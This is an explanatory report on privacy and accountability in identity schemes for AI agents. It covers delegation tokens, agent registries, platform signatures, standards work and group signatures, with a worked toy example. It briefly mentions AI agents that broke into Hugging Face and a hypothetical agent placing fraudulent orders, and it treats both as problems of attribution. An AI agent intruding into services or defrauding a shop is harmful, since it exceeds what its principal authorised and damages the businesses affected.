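# Privacy and accountability in identity schemes for autonomous AI agents

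## What an agent's identity must show and what it can hide

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on outside services, such as booking trips, filling in forms and sending money, with little or no step-by-step human direction. An identity scheme for agents is a set of rules and cryptographic methods that an agent uses to prove something about itself, or about whoever it works for, to those services. The services want to know who is responsible when something goes wrong, but many users would prefer that nobody could assemble a record of everything they had delegated. Most of the dispute about agent identity concerns how far a single scheme can satisfy both the services and these users.

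Some of the confusion comes from the word "identity". Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) lists several reasons a service might identify an agent, including settling liability, keeping out attackers and protecting a business that depends on people seeing advertisements. These purposes require different information, and some do not require identity at all. For example, an airline checking whether an agent may spend £400 needs proof of permission, which need not name the person who gave it.

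### The parties and the two links

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent platform is the company that runs the agent, often on its own machines. Meta's Muse, a consumer agent launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3% of requests in a sample of Muse's traffic examined by the security firm DataDome came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. A shop that Muse visits therefore sees a data centre's IP address instead of the one for the customer's home connection.

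An issuer checks a principal and gives it a credential or a membership key. A verifier is a service that checks what an agent presents before dealing with it. A presentation is a single act of proving to a verifier that one holds a valid credential. Some schemes add an opener, an authority that can identify the principal behind an anonymous signature, credential or pseudonym. One organisation can play several of these roles, and the combination greatly affects how much it can see. A platform that is also the issuer and opener can see nearly everything its customers do, even if the cryptography hides their identities from verifiers.

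Attribution means tracing a harmful action to an agent, and the agent to a responsible principal. Either link can fail while the other holds. A shop may have complete records showing that one agent placed twelve orders without knowing whose agent it was. Or a platform may know every customer by name but lack the logs that would show whose agent placed the orders. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in proposals from a workshop on infrastructure for agents, worry most about the link from agent to principal. Investigators eventually traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to OpenAI. Hadfield's group expects harder cases, such as a malicious deployer who covers their tracks, or an AI with no human principal running on poorly monitored machines.

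### Four errands in one day

Suppose a woman has an agent that runs her errands. In one day, it asks a clinic about a treatment, searches for a flat, and requests quotes from several builders. It also places fraudulent orders with a shop, which ships the goods but is never paid. The shop cannot tell from the orders alone whether she told the agent to cheat, someone else took control of the agent, or it went wrong on its own.

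If the agent gives the same email address or long-lived key everywhere, the clinic, the letting agency and the builders can match their records. None of them needs the others' records, and a letting agency might well turn down a tenant it believed to be ill. Web tracking already creates this problem, but agents make it worse because their requests tend to include reasons and limits that a browsing history lacks. Flanagan contrasts knowing that somebody looked at airline sites with knowing that they need a flight suited to a medical condition, below a certain price, in time for a job interview that their employer must not hear about.

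One remedy is a per-task identity, which the agent uses for only one task. The clinic and the letting agency then have no common name to match, but the shop is left with a name that the agent will not use again. Three questions therefore apply to any scheme: what each service learns, whether the services can match their records, and who can find the person behind the agent after a fraud.

### Properties that pull against one another

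Anonymity means that an observer cannot tell which principal in a group was behind an action. The group is called the anonymity set, and a principal is much harder to identify among four million customers than among the six people who use an obscure platform. Anonymity conflicts directly with accountability, since a shop that cannot tell its visitors apart has to treat the one cheat and all the honest customers alike.

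Pseudonymity is weaker than anonymity because the agent acts under a lasting name, though one that does not reveal the principal's legal name. This lets a service recognise agents that have behaved well and block those that have not, but it also lets the service build up a record of the principal over time. A pairwise pseudonym limits that record because it stays the same with one verifier and is different with every other. For example, a clinic can recognise a returning patient, but a letting agency does not have the pseudonym it would need to ask the clinic about her.

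Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell whether two actions came from the same agent or principal. Making each action anonymous does not guarantee it. If all four errands carry the same meaningless tag, no single errand may identify the woman, but few people want that treatment, a flat in that street and that building work in the same week, so linking the errands can identify her. Unlinkability also makes it harder for services to protect one another, because a shop that lost goods cannot warn the next shop about a visitor whom neither can recognise.

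In cryptography, traceability means that an opener can link every valid signature or presentation to some enrolled member. This deliberately limits anonymity, so every member's privacy depends on how the opener behaves. Traceability alone does not ensure that the opener identifies the right member, and identifying the wrong one is worse than identifying no one. Non-frameability prevents this by ensuring that nobody, including the issuer and the opener, can make an innocent member appear responsible. The opener must therefore back an accusation with evidence that only the accused member's secret key could have produced.

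Revocation makes a credential, key or pseudonym unusable from some point on. A verifier has to recognise a revoked credential to reject it, but unlinkability prevents verifiers from recognising credentials. A scheme that supports both revocation and unlinkability must therefore let an agent prove that its credential is not on the revocation list without revealing which credential it holds.

### Five cryptographic tools

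Nearly every scheme that tries to hide information uses the same few tools. The cryptographer David Chaum explained two of them using analogies to stationery, and his explanations are still useful.

Chaum (1985), in *Security Without Identification*, compares digital signatures to a codebook in two halves. Its owner makes it by pairing English words at random. The front half turns each word into its code word, and the back half turns the code word into the original. The owner keeps the front half as a private key and gives out the back half as a public key. If a message decodes into sensible English with the back half, it must have come from whoever holds the front half. A forger could re-sort the back half of a paper codebook to recover the front half, but in the real version both halves are very long numbers, and computing the private one from the public one is infeasible.

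Chaum called the public key in a key pair a "digital pseudonym". Anyone can generate a new pair in a moment, so an agent can easily take on a new identity. For the same reason, a key alone reveals nothing about the agent's principal, so somebody has to vouch for the key.

A blind signature lets an issuer vouch for something without seeing it. In Chaum's analogy, a customer puts a slip of paper into an envelope lined with carbon paper and takes it to a bank. The bank deducts a dollar from the customer's account and stamps the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the stamp onto the slip. The customer throws the envelope away and spends the slip. When a shop deposits the slip, the bank recognises its own stamp and pays, but it has stamped many envelopes and cannot tell which one held this slip.

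In the numerical version, the bank has a public exponent $b$ and a private exponent $b'$. The scheme uses a special arithmetic in which raising a number to one exponent undoes raising it to the other.

1. The customer's device picks a note number $n$ and a random number $r$, and sends the bank $n \cdot r^b$. The random factor is the envelope.
2. The bank raises what it receives to its private power, which gives $n^{b'} \cdot r$, and sends that back.
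3. The device divides by $r$. What remains is $n^{b'}$, the bank's signature on a number that the bank has never seen.

For any withdrawal and any deposit, exactly one value of $r$ would connect them. The bank's records therefore fit every possible pairing equally well, and no amount of computing can pick out the true one. Because numbers are easy to copy, the bank also keeps a list of the note numbers it has accepted and refuses repeats. If the stamp means "an enrolled customer holds this" instead of "worth one dollar", the note becomes a credential that an agent can use once.

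To make a cryptographic commitment, a sender combines a secret value with a random number and publishes the result. Nobody can read the secret from the result, and the sender cannot later claim that it contained a different secret. An agent could commit to its principal's identity at the start of a task and reveal it only if a dispute arose.

Public-key encryption reverses the roles that the two keys play in a signature. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The woman's agent can therefore encrypt her name to an opener's public key and attach the result to each order, which hides her from the shop but leaves a way to identify her later. The shop stores the encrypted text but cannot read it or tell whether it contains her name, somebody else's, or nonsense.

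A zero-knowledge proof fills that gap by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, but a friend says one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the colour-blind person has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red. Practical systems derive the coin tosses from a scrambling function applied to the proof itself, so the agent can send a single message instead of answering repeated questions. The agent might prove, for example,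 that "this locked box contains the name on a credential that the issuer signed". Group signatures, which let a member sign on behalf of a group, and anonymous credentials, which let a holder prove a fact without being recognisable, are both built from parts like these.

### How agents differ from the people who use them

Identity systems for people rely on each person having one body and being able to do only so much in a day. Hadfield and colleagues point out that an operator can fork an agent into separate versions, clone it, or merge it with another, and they want identifiers that work for agents that exist for "20 milliseconds or 20 years". Copying is the most serious problem because a clone made together with its keys can present the same credential as the original, and a verifier that receives a valid proof can't tell how many copies are using that credential.

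Sub-agents raise a different problem. The woman's agent may start a second agent to search for flats and a third to compare rents, and the letting agency then has to deal with a program she never set up and may not know about. Flanagan reports that standards engineers meeting in San Francisco found they had often failed to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. The distinction matters a lot to the defrauded shop, because the software's name leads to a product with perhaps millions of users, while the instance's name may lead to a process that ended seconds after the order went through.

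Identity schemes also have trouble with agents that run briefly or present credentials often. If verifiers refresh their list of revoked keys every hour, an agent that runs for ten seconds will usually finish before they learn that its key has been revoked. An agent that makes thousands of presentations a day needs either thousands of single-use credentials or one it can reuse without letting observers link the presentations, and each extra presentation gives observers more data to correlate.

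### How much agent traffic there is

For now, agents make up a very small part of web traffic. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) measured 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November 2026 and classed 44% as bots and 0.2% as agents, meaning AI assistants that drive a real browser on a person's behalf. The 0.2% figure is rough because the sample comes from a few dozen customers of a detection service that Packer's firm sells, and sites that sign up probably already suspect a bot problem. However, the firm has little reason to understate the share of agents, since it sells agent detection.

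Much larger figures for agent traffic are in circulation, but they include other automated traffic. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web, announced in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" had crossed a threshold because more than half of all internet traffic was non-human. Hadfield and colleagues cite the same figure as a sign of how agents are spreading, but it covers all automated traffic, including crawlers that collect text for training models. Pogorelec notes that two Meta crawlers account for 49.7% of DataDome's count of nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026. Requests from agents that work through a browser came to 58.2 million in September.

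Agent traffic is growing, though. That September figure was up from 12.5 million in August, and HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly series from another security vendor, shows the same surge. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that the October edition of the series put agent traffic at 2.6 times September's level and roughly eight times August's. Most of these requests are for research. In October, 85% went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkouts. Packer quotes Microsoft data in which a quarter of agent sessions reach a checkout, but a session contains many requests, so the two sets of numbers may well be compatible.

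*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a figure from Arkose Labs, which also sells fraud protection, that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September carried no verified identity disclosure. Services have to guess who an agent is from its behaviour and whatever label the software sends, and many respond by blocking agents. The blocking rate that HUMAN Security recorded for agent traffic reached 21.9% in August. The woman's inquiry to the clinic could fail simply because the clinic couldn't tell her agent from a nuisance.

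### Accountability without identification

Four decades ago, Chaum proposed a way for services to hold people to account without knowing who they are. He was writing about payment cards and national identity numbers, and feared that computers would let organisations combine their records into a dossier on everyone. Under his proposal, each person would use a different pseudonym with each organisation, and a one-time pseudonym for transactions such as shop purchases. To stop people from collecting spare identities, an "is-a-person" organisation would check each person's thumbprint and give them one signature. It would hold the thumbprints but could not link them to anything.

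Chaum's scheme holds people accountable by denying them credentials they need if they default or commit serious abuse. In his credit example, a clearinghouse gives a customer a credential worth $100 of credit and expects a matching credential back within a year. The customer shows the first credential to a shop under another pseudonym, receives the matching one after paying, and returns it to the clearinghouse. A customer who never pays has nothing to return, so the clearinghouse stops vouching for them. The clearinghouse never learns which shop lost the money, and the shop never learns the customer's pseudonym with the clearinghouse. In a wider version, people would periodically obtain a "no serious abuse" credential, with a delay so that they could contest a complaint before other organisations began to refuse them.

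Chaum acknowledged that if someone goes "underground", a transaction system can only prevent further transactions, so the shop in the running example would not get its goods back. His design also assumed a small computer that its owner trusted completely, and a secret number that the owner typed in to allow each transaction. An agent that runs on a platform's machines and acts without asking for approval meets neither condition, so his argument needs further work before it applies to such agents.

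Current proposals differ in how much of Chaum's claim they accept. Some would have every agent carry the name of the party behind it. Others would hide that party from the services the agent uses but give some authority the means to identify it. A third group, closest to Chaum's own position, would limit the harm anyone can do anonymously and exclude abusers, without giving anyone the power to name them.

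## The case for naming who is behind every agent

The most direct way to make someone answerable for an agent is to attach that person's name to it before it acts. Supporters argue that people harmed by an agent need someone to sue, that services must decide whom to trust before dealing with them, and that bans and reputations only work if identities persist. They add that most of the technology is already in everyday use.

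### What a name is for

Liability is the strongest argument for naming who is behind an agent. Even Flanagan, who worries about what identification does to privacy, calls it "perhaps the most compelling reason" to identify an agent that does anything consequential. If an agent overspends or leaks a confidential document, somebody has to work out who took part, what authority they had and what they did. Persona (2026), which sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest, wants every action to be "traceable to the verified human or organization that authorized it". Without that link, the company argues, an audit trail shows what happened but not who is accountable.

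The law already has rules for people who act through others. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be liable for acts that a reasonable outsider would think she had authorised, even if she hadn't. It also discusses a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the company responsible. However, that customer knew whose chatbot it was. The shop in the running example might have an equally good claim against the woman whose agent placed the fraudulent orders, but it can't bring the claim until it finds her.

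The argument from trust is more mixed. South and colleagues imagine a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a patient's claim. An impostor could submit false bills, so the insurer needs to know that it is dealing with the hospital. In another of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal that treats it as able to do whatever the doctor can. The agent reads only text, so it misses a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end of the agent's diagnosis. The portal could have requested a human review if it had received information about the agent's limits. This example supports giving services more information about the agent's software, but not about the people behind it.

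A ban only works if the banned agent has a lasting identity, since an agent whose key a shop has blocked can return with a new one. A name that an issuer has checked against a real person is much harder to replace, and it lets honest customers carry a good record from one service to the next. For a ban at a single shop, though, a pairwise pseudonym would work just as well, provided the issuer gives each person only one per shop. Using the same name across shops becomes useful when they want to share their bans.

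### One delegation, step by step

South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions.

Their design extends two widely used protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar service reads an itinerary held by an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login, in which an OpenID provider such as Google confirms who the user is. Both rely on tokens, short data records that a service can check. The woman's purchase would work as follows.

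1. She logs in to her OpenID provider, which signs a user ID token with information about her. Everyday logins already use this kind of token.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the platform does it in the background when it creates the agent. The agent's own token contains a unique identifier, and can also include its documentation, known limitations and relationships to other AI systems.
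3. She signs a delegation token that points to the other two tokens, sets a scope for what the agent may do, and gives an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has withdrawn permission. She can add a summary of the agent's goal and an address for logs.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the shop, either directly or inside a verifiable credential, a standard format for signed claims.
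5. The shop checks the signatures and confirms that the delegation token refers to a valid user token and a properly issued agent token. It also checks that the permission is still in force and that the order falls within the scope.

If $T_u$ is the user's token, $T_a$ is the agent's token and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, then the delegation token is roughly

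$$D = \mathrm{Sign}_u\big(H(T_u),\ H(T_a),\ \text{scope},\ \text{expiry}\big).$$

The fingerprints prevent anyone from moving her permission to a different agent, because another agent's token would have a different fingerprint and her signature would no longer match.

The shop should keep the tokens with its record of the order. If the payment fails, it has a signed chain linking the order to the agent and the agent to the woman, along with evidence of the limits she set. If her token allowed £50 and the shop accepted an order for £400, the shop ignored a limit it could see. South and colleagues compare their scheme to the security procedures in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted. Under that law, a party that skips an agreed procedure may have to bear the cost of an error the procedure would have caught.

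The tokens can't show whether the woman told her agent to cheat, and her signature may not come from her. Everyday logins don't give users a signing key, so the platform would probably hold one and sign for her. The delegation token would then be evidence of what the platform reported about her wishes, which is weaker than evidence directly from her. The name can also be unreliable, because South and colleagues would allow the delegation to rest on an email account, which a fraudster can open in a minute.

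The scope is useful only if ordinary software can enforce it. South and colleagues consider plain-English instructions too ambiguous to stand alone, since a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different settings. They propose having a language model translate the instructions into structured rules about particular resources, which the user then reviews. The woman might write "get quotes from builders but don't agree to anything", and approve a rule that lets the agent use the builders' enquiry forms but blocks payments. She could miss a mistake in the translation, and if the agent asks for her approval too often, she may start granting it without reading the requests.

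The same method could cover sub-agents. The sub-agent that searches for flats would receive the limits in plain language and reply with its own structured reading of them. The woman or her main agent would approve that reading, and the sub-agent would later return a receipt for what it did.

### How ready the tools are

The claim that the tools exist today is about half right. South and colleagues call OAuth and OpenID Connect "battle-tested" and say their approach can be deployed immediately. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from an industry group, likewise shows companies how to extend their existing identity systems to agents instead of replacing them. It recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own lifecycle and accountability. This would be a real improvement, since many agents now borrow their user's logged-in session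 or share a password-like secret with other programs.

The people who maintain these systems are more cautious. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), the body behind OpenID Connect, told the US government in March that agents expect fine-grained answers from an identity layer that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the engineers responsible for OAuth spent September's meetings asking whether some of its long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The proposals they discussed are at different stages, and discussion does not make them standards.

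South and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks in their design. The user may have to sign in separately for each service the agent visits, just as someone setting up a new email program has to log in to every account. The more serious drawback is that all of these logins go through the OpenID provider. In the running example, the provider could see that the woman's agent went to a clinic, a letting agency, several builders and a shop, even if none of them shared any records.

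### Registries and IDs for agents

Another approach puts the information in a registry that services can consult. Identity companies market this idea as "know your agent", after the know-your-customer rules that require banks to check who their clients are. The registry's operator checks the company or person responsible for an agent, then lists the agent's identifier and public key alongside the result. The operator can also record complaints and withdraw an entry, which bans the agent from every participating service at once.

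Chan and colleagues made an early academic case for a similar scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They compare AI systems to aircraft, whose identifiers each pick out a single plane, such as one Boeing 747, and lead to information about its model. They would attach an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and give the parties dealing with it access to associated information. A user could check whether the system has a safety certificate, an investigator could find out whom to investigate after an incident, and someone who sees the system malfunctioning could find out whom to contact to shut it down. They think IDs are most warranted where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by moving money or contacting people, and do not call for IDs everywhere.

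An ID for an instance need not name its principal. South and colleagues refer readers to Chan's work for what an agent's token might contain, but they keep the user's identity in a separate token. If an entry leads only to the company running the agent, the defrauded shop must rely on that company's records and willingness to help to identify the principal.

Companies already have public registers to build on. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* that organisations including GLEIF, a foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for legal entities, are developing trust and human-approval layers for agents. Vouched, an identity-verification company, demonstrated a framework with delegation credentials and audit trails in April, according to the minutes of a W3C group on web credentials. It has donated the specification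 to outside bodies, hoping it will become a standard.

A registry of businesses is relatively easy to defend because companies already trade under public names, but a registry of private individuals would be more troubling. If services query it each time an agent arrives, its operator learns much the same about a user's day as an OpenID provider would. Services could avoid this by downloading the whole list, but then each would hold a directory of people who use agents.

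### Official and standards work in late 2026

In the United States, much of the official work starts with agents inside organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February concept paper from NIST, the US standards agency, asks how a company might identify agents in its own systems and what metadata they need. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a note on the project by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the planned demonstration will cover internal agents that an organisation can already see and control. NIST also began a blog series in August with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in late October. These posts are still far from a standard that a shop could require visiting agents to meet.

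The intelligence agencies have a similar focus. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) covers a speech by Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer. Cossa said that security practice had gone from granting as little access as possible to giving an agent everything it needs to operate independently, and that success depends on starting with "a common identity system". The government does not yet have one across its agencies, and Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

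This work supports naming everyone less strongly than it may seem to, because an employer that gives its agents distinct identities already knows who its employees are and usually has a right to see what they do at work. A letting agency dealing with a stranger's agent has neither that knowledge nor that right.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is looking at agents that cross from one organisation to another. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session on how to establish who initiated an action, under what authority, and how the permissions changed along the way. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session under the same name took place at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November. The work is at a very early stage, since the agenda set aside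 half an hour for open discussion of what a working group should cover and barred presentations of specific solutions.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the best picture of what such a standard might look like, though it is a draft with no official standing. In one of its examples, a user asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. To get a refund, she needs to show which of the three agents went wrong.

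Under the proposal, each party keeps its own records. The user's side records the request and any approvals, the agents record their actions and what they delegate, and the services record what they carried out. Requests carry a shared trace identifier so that an auditor can later join the records. A sample record shows "agent-42" creating a calendar event on behalf of "user-123", along with the permission in force and a reference to the instruction that led to the action. A record like this could help establish whether the woman in the running example asked for the fraudulent orders, which the delegation token alone cannot do.

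Kühlewind and Birkholz check the agent's records against those that services keep independently, because they do not trust the agent to report on itself. They accept that their system fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

### Naming only the platform

A more modest approach identifies the platform but not its customer. A program visiting a website usually identifies itself with a line of text called the user-agent string, which any other program can copy. South and colleagues consider this inadequate for security. Web Bot Auth, which Kühlewind lists among the efforts that overlap with the auditing work, adds a digital signature.

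The platform creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a known address on its web domain. When an agent sends a request, the platform signs selected parts of it, including the destination site's name, and adds signing and expiry times. The site looks up the platform's public key and checks the signature. If it is valid, someone holding the platform's private key signed a request to this site within the stated period. Another site can't reuse the signature, because it covers the original destination's name.

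The signature contains nothing about who the customer is or what she has permitted. This helps her privacy because the clinic and the letting agency see only a platform that may have millions of users. It is less useful to the shop after the fraud, when the shop has to send the signed requests to the platform and ask it to search its logs for the customer responsible. The platform is in effect an opener, but no cryptography forces it to answer or proves that it has named the right customer.

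If the platform refuses to help, the shop can block it. Suppose the platform has four million customers and 400 of them are cheats. A block keeps out the 400 cheats but also 3,999,600 honest customers, whose business the shop loses. Supporters could reply that the threat of a block gives platforms a reason to police their own customers, as it does for email providers that tolerate spam. This probably works on small platforms, but the threat is hardly credible against a very large one, and Rijo has described agent traffic as a two-company town. Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials partly so that sites can limit one abusive user without punishing everyone on the same platform.

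### What the records would reveal

The main objection to naming everyone is what services could learn about a person by connecting an agent's actions to them. An agent's requests can reveal a person's aims and constraints as well as their visits, as in Flanagan's example of the flight to a job interview, and can show which decisions the person was willing to hand over. Someone might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or to look for a new contract without alerting current clients. Flanagan argues that software can be identified as an agent without identifying its user, but that the information exchanged to establish trust in the agent could still identify the user.

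The proposed identity schemes can themselves reveal what a user is doing. The delegation token that South and colleagues describe can include a summary of the agent's goal, so that a service can direct the agent to the right place. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that audit records reveal much about the user's intent and may include the agent's reasoning. The identifier that lets an auditor join records across services also lets others follow the user across them. Even without the content of the records, the tracing data can reveal how large a task was, who took part and how the agents divided the work. If the woman's errands shared one trace identifier, the letting agency could learn that her request for a flat belonged to the same job as an inquiry to a clinic.

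Supporters of identification reply that technical limits and access rules can deal with the privacy risks. South and colleagues favour separate credentials for separate parts of a person's life and selective disclosure, in which the agent reveals only the claims a service needs. They also suggest pairwise pseudonyms to limit tracking by OpenID providers. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let services store fingerprints of sensitive content instead of the content, encrypt the tracing identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, and replace the list of participants with an opaque code whenever a task leaves an organisation.

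These measures would help a good deal, and the letting agency does not need to see anything about the clinic. But selective disclosure alone does not stop services from linking an agent's uses of a credential. In common credential formats, the issuer's signature is a long number that stays the same each time the agent shows the credential, so two services can match it even if the agent reveals nothing else. Issuing a batch of single-use credentials prevents this matching, though the issuer may still be able to recognise each one.

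Selective disclosure hides only what a service does not ask for, so even with better formats it can't hide the woman's name from a service that insists on seeing it. If the clinic and the letting agency both require her name, they can match their records however little else her agent tells them. They could instead accept proof that some authority can find her name if necessary. Her errands would then not need to share an identifier that either service could read, but her privacy would depend on that authority.

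## Anonymity that an authority can lift: group signatures

A group signature proves that an enrolled member of a group signed a request, without showing which member. In a dispute, an authority called the opener can identify the signer. Supporters argue that services rarely need a customer's name before dealing with her. In the running example, only the shop needs the woman's name, and only after the payment has failed.

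He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, make the legal case for having an opener. Monitoring, reputation systems and limits on what agents may do can reduce fraud, but none gives a cheated shop anyone to sue. To sue, the shop needs a reliable way to trace the harmful action to a specific legal person.

### From one manager to two authorities

David Chaum, who had argued in 1985 that services could hold people accountable without knowing their names, introduced group signatures with Eugène van Heyst in 1991. A single group manager gave out the members' keys and kept a secret key that could reveal who had signed. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of privacy-preserving signatures by Chator, Green and Tiwari, recounts that the size of signatures in the first schemes depended on the number of members. In some of these schemes, members could also combine their keys to work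 out someone else's. By 2000, cryptographers had schemes whose signatures stayed the same size regardless of group size, which a platform with four million customers would need.

Researchers took longer to agree on what made a scheme secure. They had a growing list of overlapping requirements, such as unlinkability and resistance to framing, but no settled definitions. In *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003), Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi replaced the list with two strong properties, full anonymity and full traceability, and showed that these implied all the others. Their model assumed a fixed membership and a trusted party that generates everyone's keys. In a 2004 sequel with the same main title, Bellare, Shi and Zhang covered groups that people can join at any time and divided the manager's job between an issuer and an opener.

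### Joining, signing and opening

Suppose an identity company acts as the issuer and a consumer ombudsman as the opener. A modern scheme has five main procedures.

1. **Join.** The woman shows the issuer who she is. Her device picks a secret key and computes a tag from it. She signs the tag with an ordinary key already registered in her name, and the issuer certifies the tag and records it.
2. **Sign.** Her agent signs each request with the secret key and the certificate. The signed text should include the service's name, the time and the details of the request, so that nobody can pass the signature off as belonging to another request.
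3. **Verify.** The service checks the signature against one public key that covers the whole group.
4. **Open.** After the fraud, the shop sends the signed order to the ombudsman, who recovers the tag and produces a proof that it is the right one.
5. **Judge.** Anyone can check that proof, including the shop, a court and the woman herself.

Early schemes had no judging procedure. *Group Signatures* (Manulis, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2012), a study for Germany's federal information security office, points out that the basic design does not stop a manager from falsely accusing a member.

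The clinic, the letting agency, the builders and the shop all check the woman's signatures against the same group key, so they cannot use the signatures to link her dealings with them. The shop can still reach her through the ombudsman. As with a delegation token, the shop learns whose key signed the order but not whether she told her agent to cheat.

### Three security games

Cryptographers define each property as a game against an attacker with realistic computing power. A scheme has the property if no such attacker can win noticeably more often than by luck.

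In the anonymity game, the attacker chooses two members and a message. The game tosses a coin $b$ to decide which of them signs, and the attacker makes a guess $d$ after seeing the signature. The attacker's advantage is

$$\Pr[d=1 \mid b=1]-\Pr[d=1 \mid b=0],$$

and it has to be negligible. Bellare and colleagues give the attacker every member's secret key and let it have any other signature opened. This means that someone who steals the woman's key next year still can't pick out the requests she signed this year. Unlinkability follows too. An attacker who could link signatures would sign something with one of the two members' keys, see whether it linked to the mystery signature, and win.

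In the traceability game, a coalition of members pools its keys and also gets the opener's key. In the 2003 version, the coalition wins if it produces a valid signature that the opener traces to nobody or to someone outside the coalition. Models that let people join the group later put false accusations into a separate game for non-frameability. In that game, the attackers can control the issuer, the opener and every member except their target. They win if they produce a signature that the target never made, along with an opening that names the target and that the judge accepts.

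These properties depend on different parties being honest.

| Property | If the issuer is dishonest | If the opener is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Holds | Fails |
| Traceability | Fails, since the issuer can enrol people who don't exist | Holds if a thief merely has the opener's key |
| Non-frameability | Holds | Holds |

The standard definitions have gaps. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025), in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures*, built a scheme that satisfies them but lets a dishonest opener produce valid signatures that correspond to no one who ever joined, even when the issuer is honest. A scheme can therefore protect every real member from framing and still leave the shop with a signature that belongs to no member. Krenn and colleagues add three requirements to close the gap: a valid signature must depend on a certificate that the issuer granted, signing must require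 the matching member's key, and nobody may obtain an accepted opening to an identity that never received membership.

Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues (2012), in *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, found another gap, which lets a dishonest member forge a proof of having made someone else's signature. If an honest customer's agent prepays for an order under a group signature, a member who forged such a proof might collect the goods or claim the refund.

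### Why the issuer should not open signatures

The issuer knows who its members are because it has to check their identities. If it could also open signatures, it could identify the signer of any signed request it obtained, and a platform acting as issuer would see a great many. An opener that could enrol members could invent one and sign in that member's name, leaving investigators with no real person to find. Manulis and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the manager's role when no single party is trusted enough to hold all of it, so that the issuer cannot identify signers and the opener cannot grant or revoke membership.

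In practice, the issuer's and opener's roles are less separate. Chow, Zhang and Zhang note that in many schemes the opener recovers only a tag and needs the issuer's membership list to match it to a name. If only the issuer has the list, it can block an opening by refusing to help. If the opener has a copy, it holds a secret list of members that it is best placed to misuse. An issuer that can refuse gives the woman some protection against a careless opener. But the platform that issued her key may be slow to help the shop identify her, because she is a paying customer.

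### A toy opening

In most schemes, the issuer gives each member a certificate on her tag. To sign a message, she encrypts the tag to the opener's public key and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted tag is the certified one and that she knows the secret key behind it. She includes the message when computing the proof, which ties the signature to that message.

A reader can do the encryption and opening by hand with small numbers, using ElGamal encryption. Arithmetic modulo 23 keeps only the remainder after division by 23, and the powers of 4 run through eleven values before they repeat. The opener picks the secret 3 and publishes 18, the remainder of $4^3=64$. The woman's secret key is 8, so her tag is 9, the remainder of $4^8$.

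To encrypt the tag, her agent picks a fresh random number $r$ and computes the pair $(4^r,\ 9\cdot 18^r)$. For the flat search it picks $r=5$ and gets $(12,4)$. For the shop's order it picks $r=2$ and gets $(16,18)$. The pairs have nothing visible in common. The opener raises the first number in each pair to the power 3 and divides the second number by the result:

$$\frac{4}{12^3}=\frac{4}{3}=9,\qquad \frac{18}{16^3}=\frac{18}{2}=9 \pmod{23}.$$

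Dividing 4 by 3 here means finding the number that gives 4 modulo 23 when multiplied by 3. That number is 9, because $3\times 9=27$, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The method works because $12^3$ and $18^5$ both equal $4^{15}$ modulo 23, so the division removes exactly the factor that encryption introduced.

Because of the zero-knowledge proof, the shop knows before shipping that the encrypted tag belongs to an enrolled member whose secret key the agent can use.

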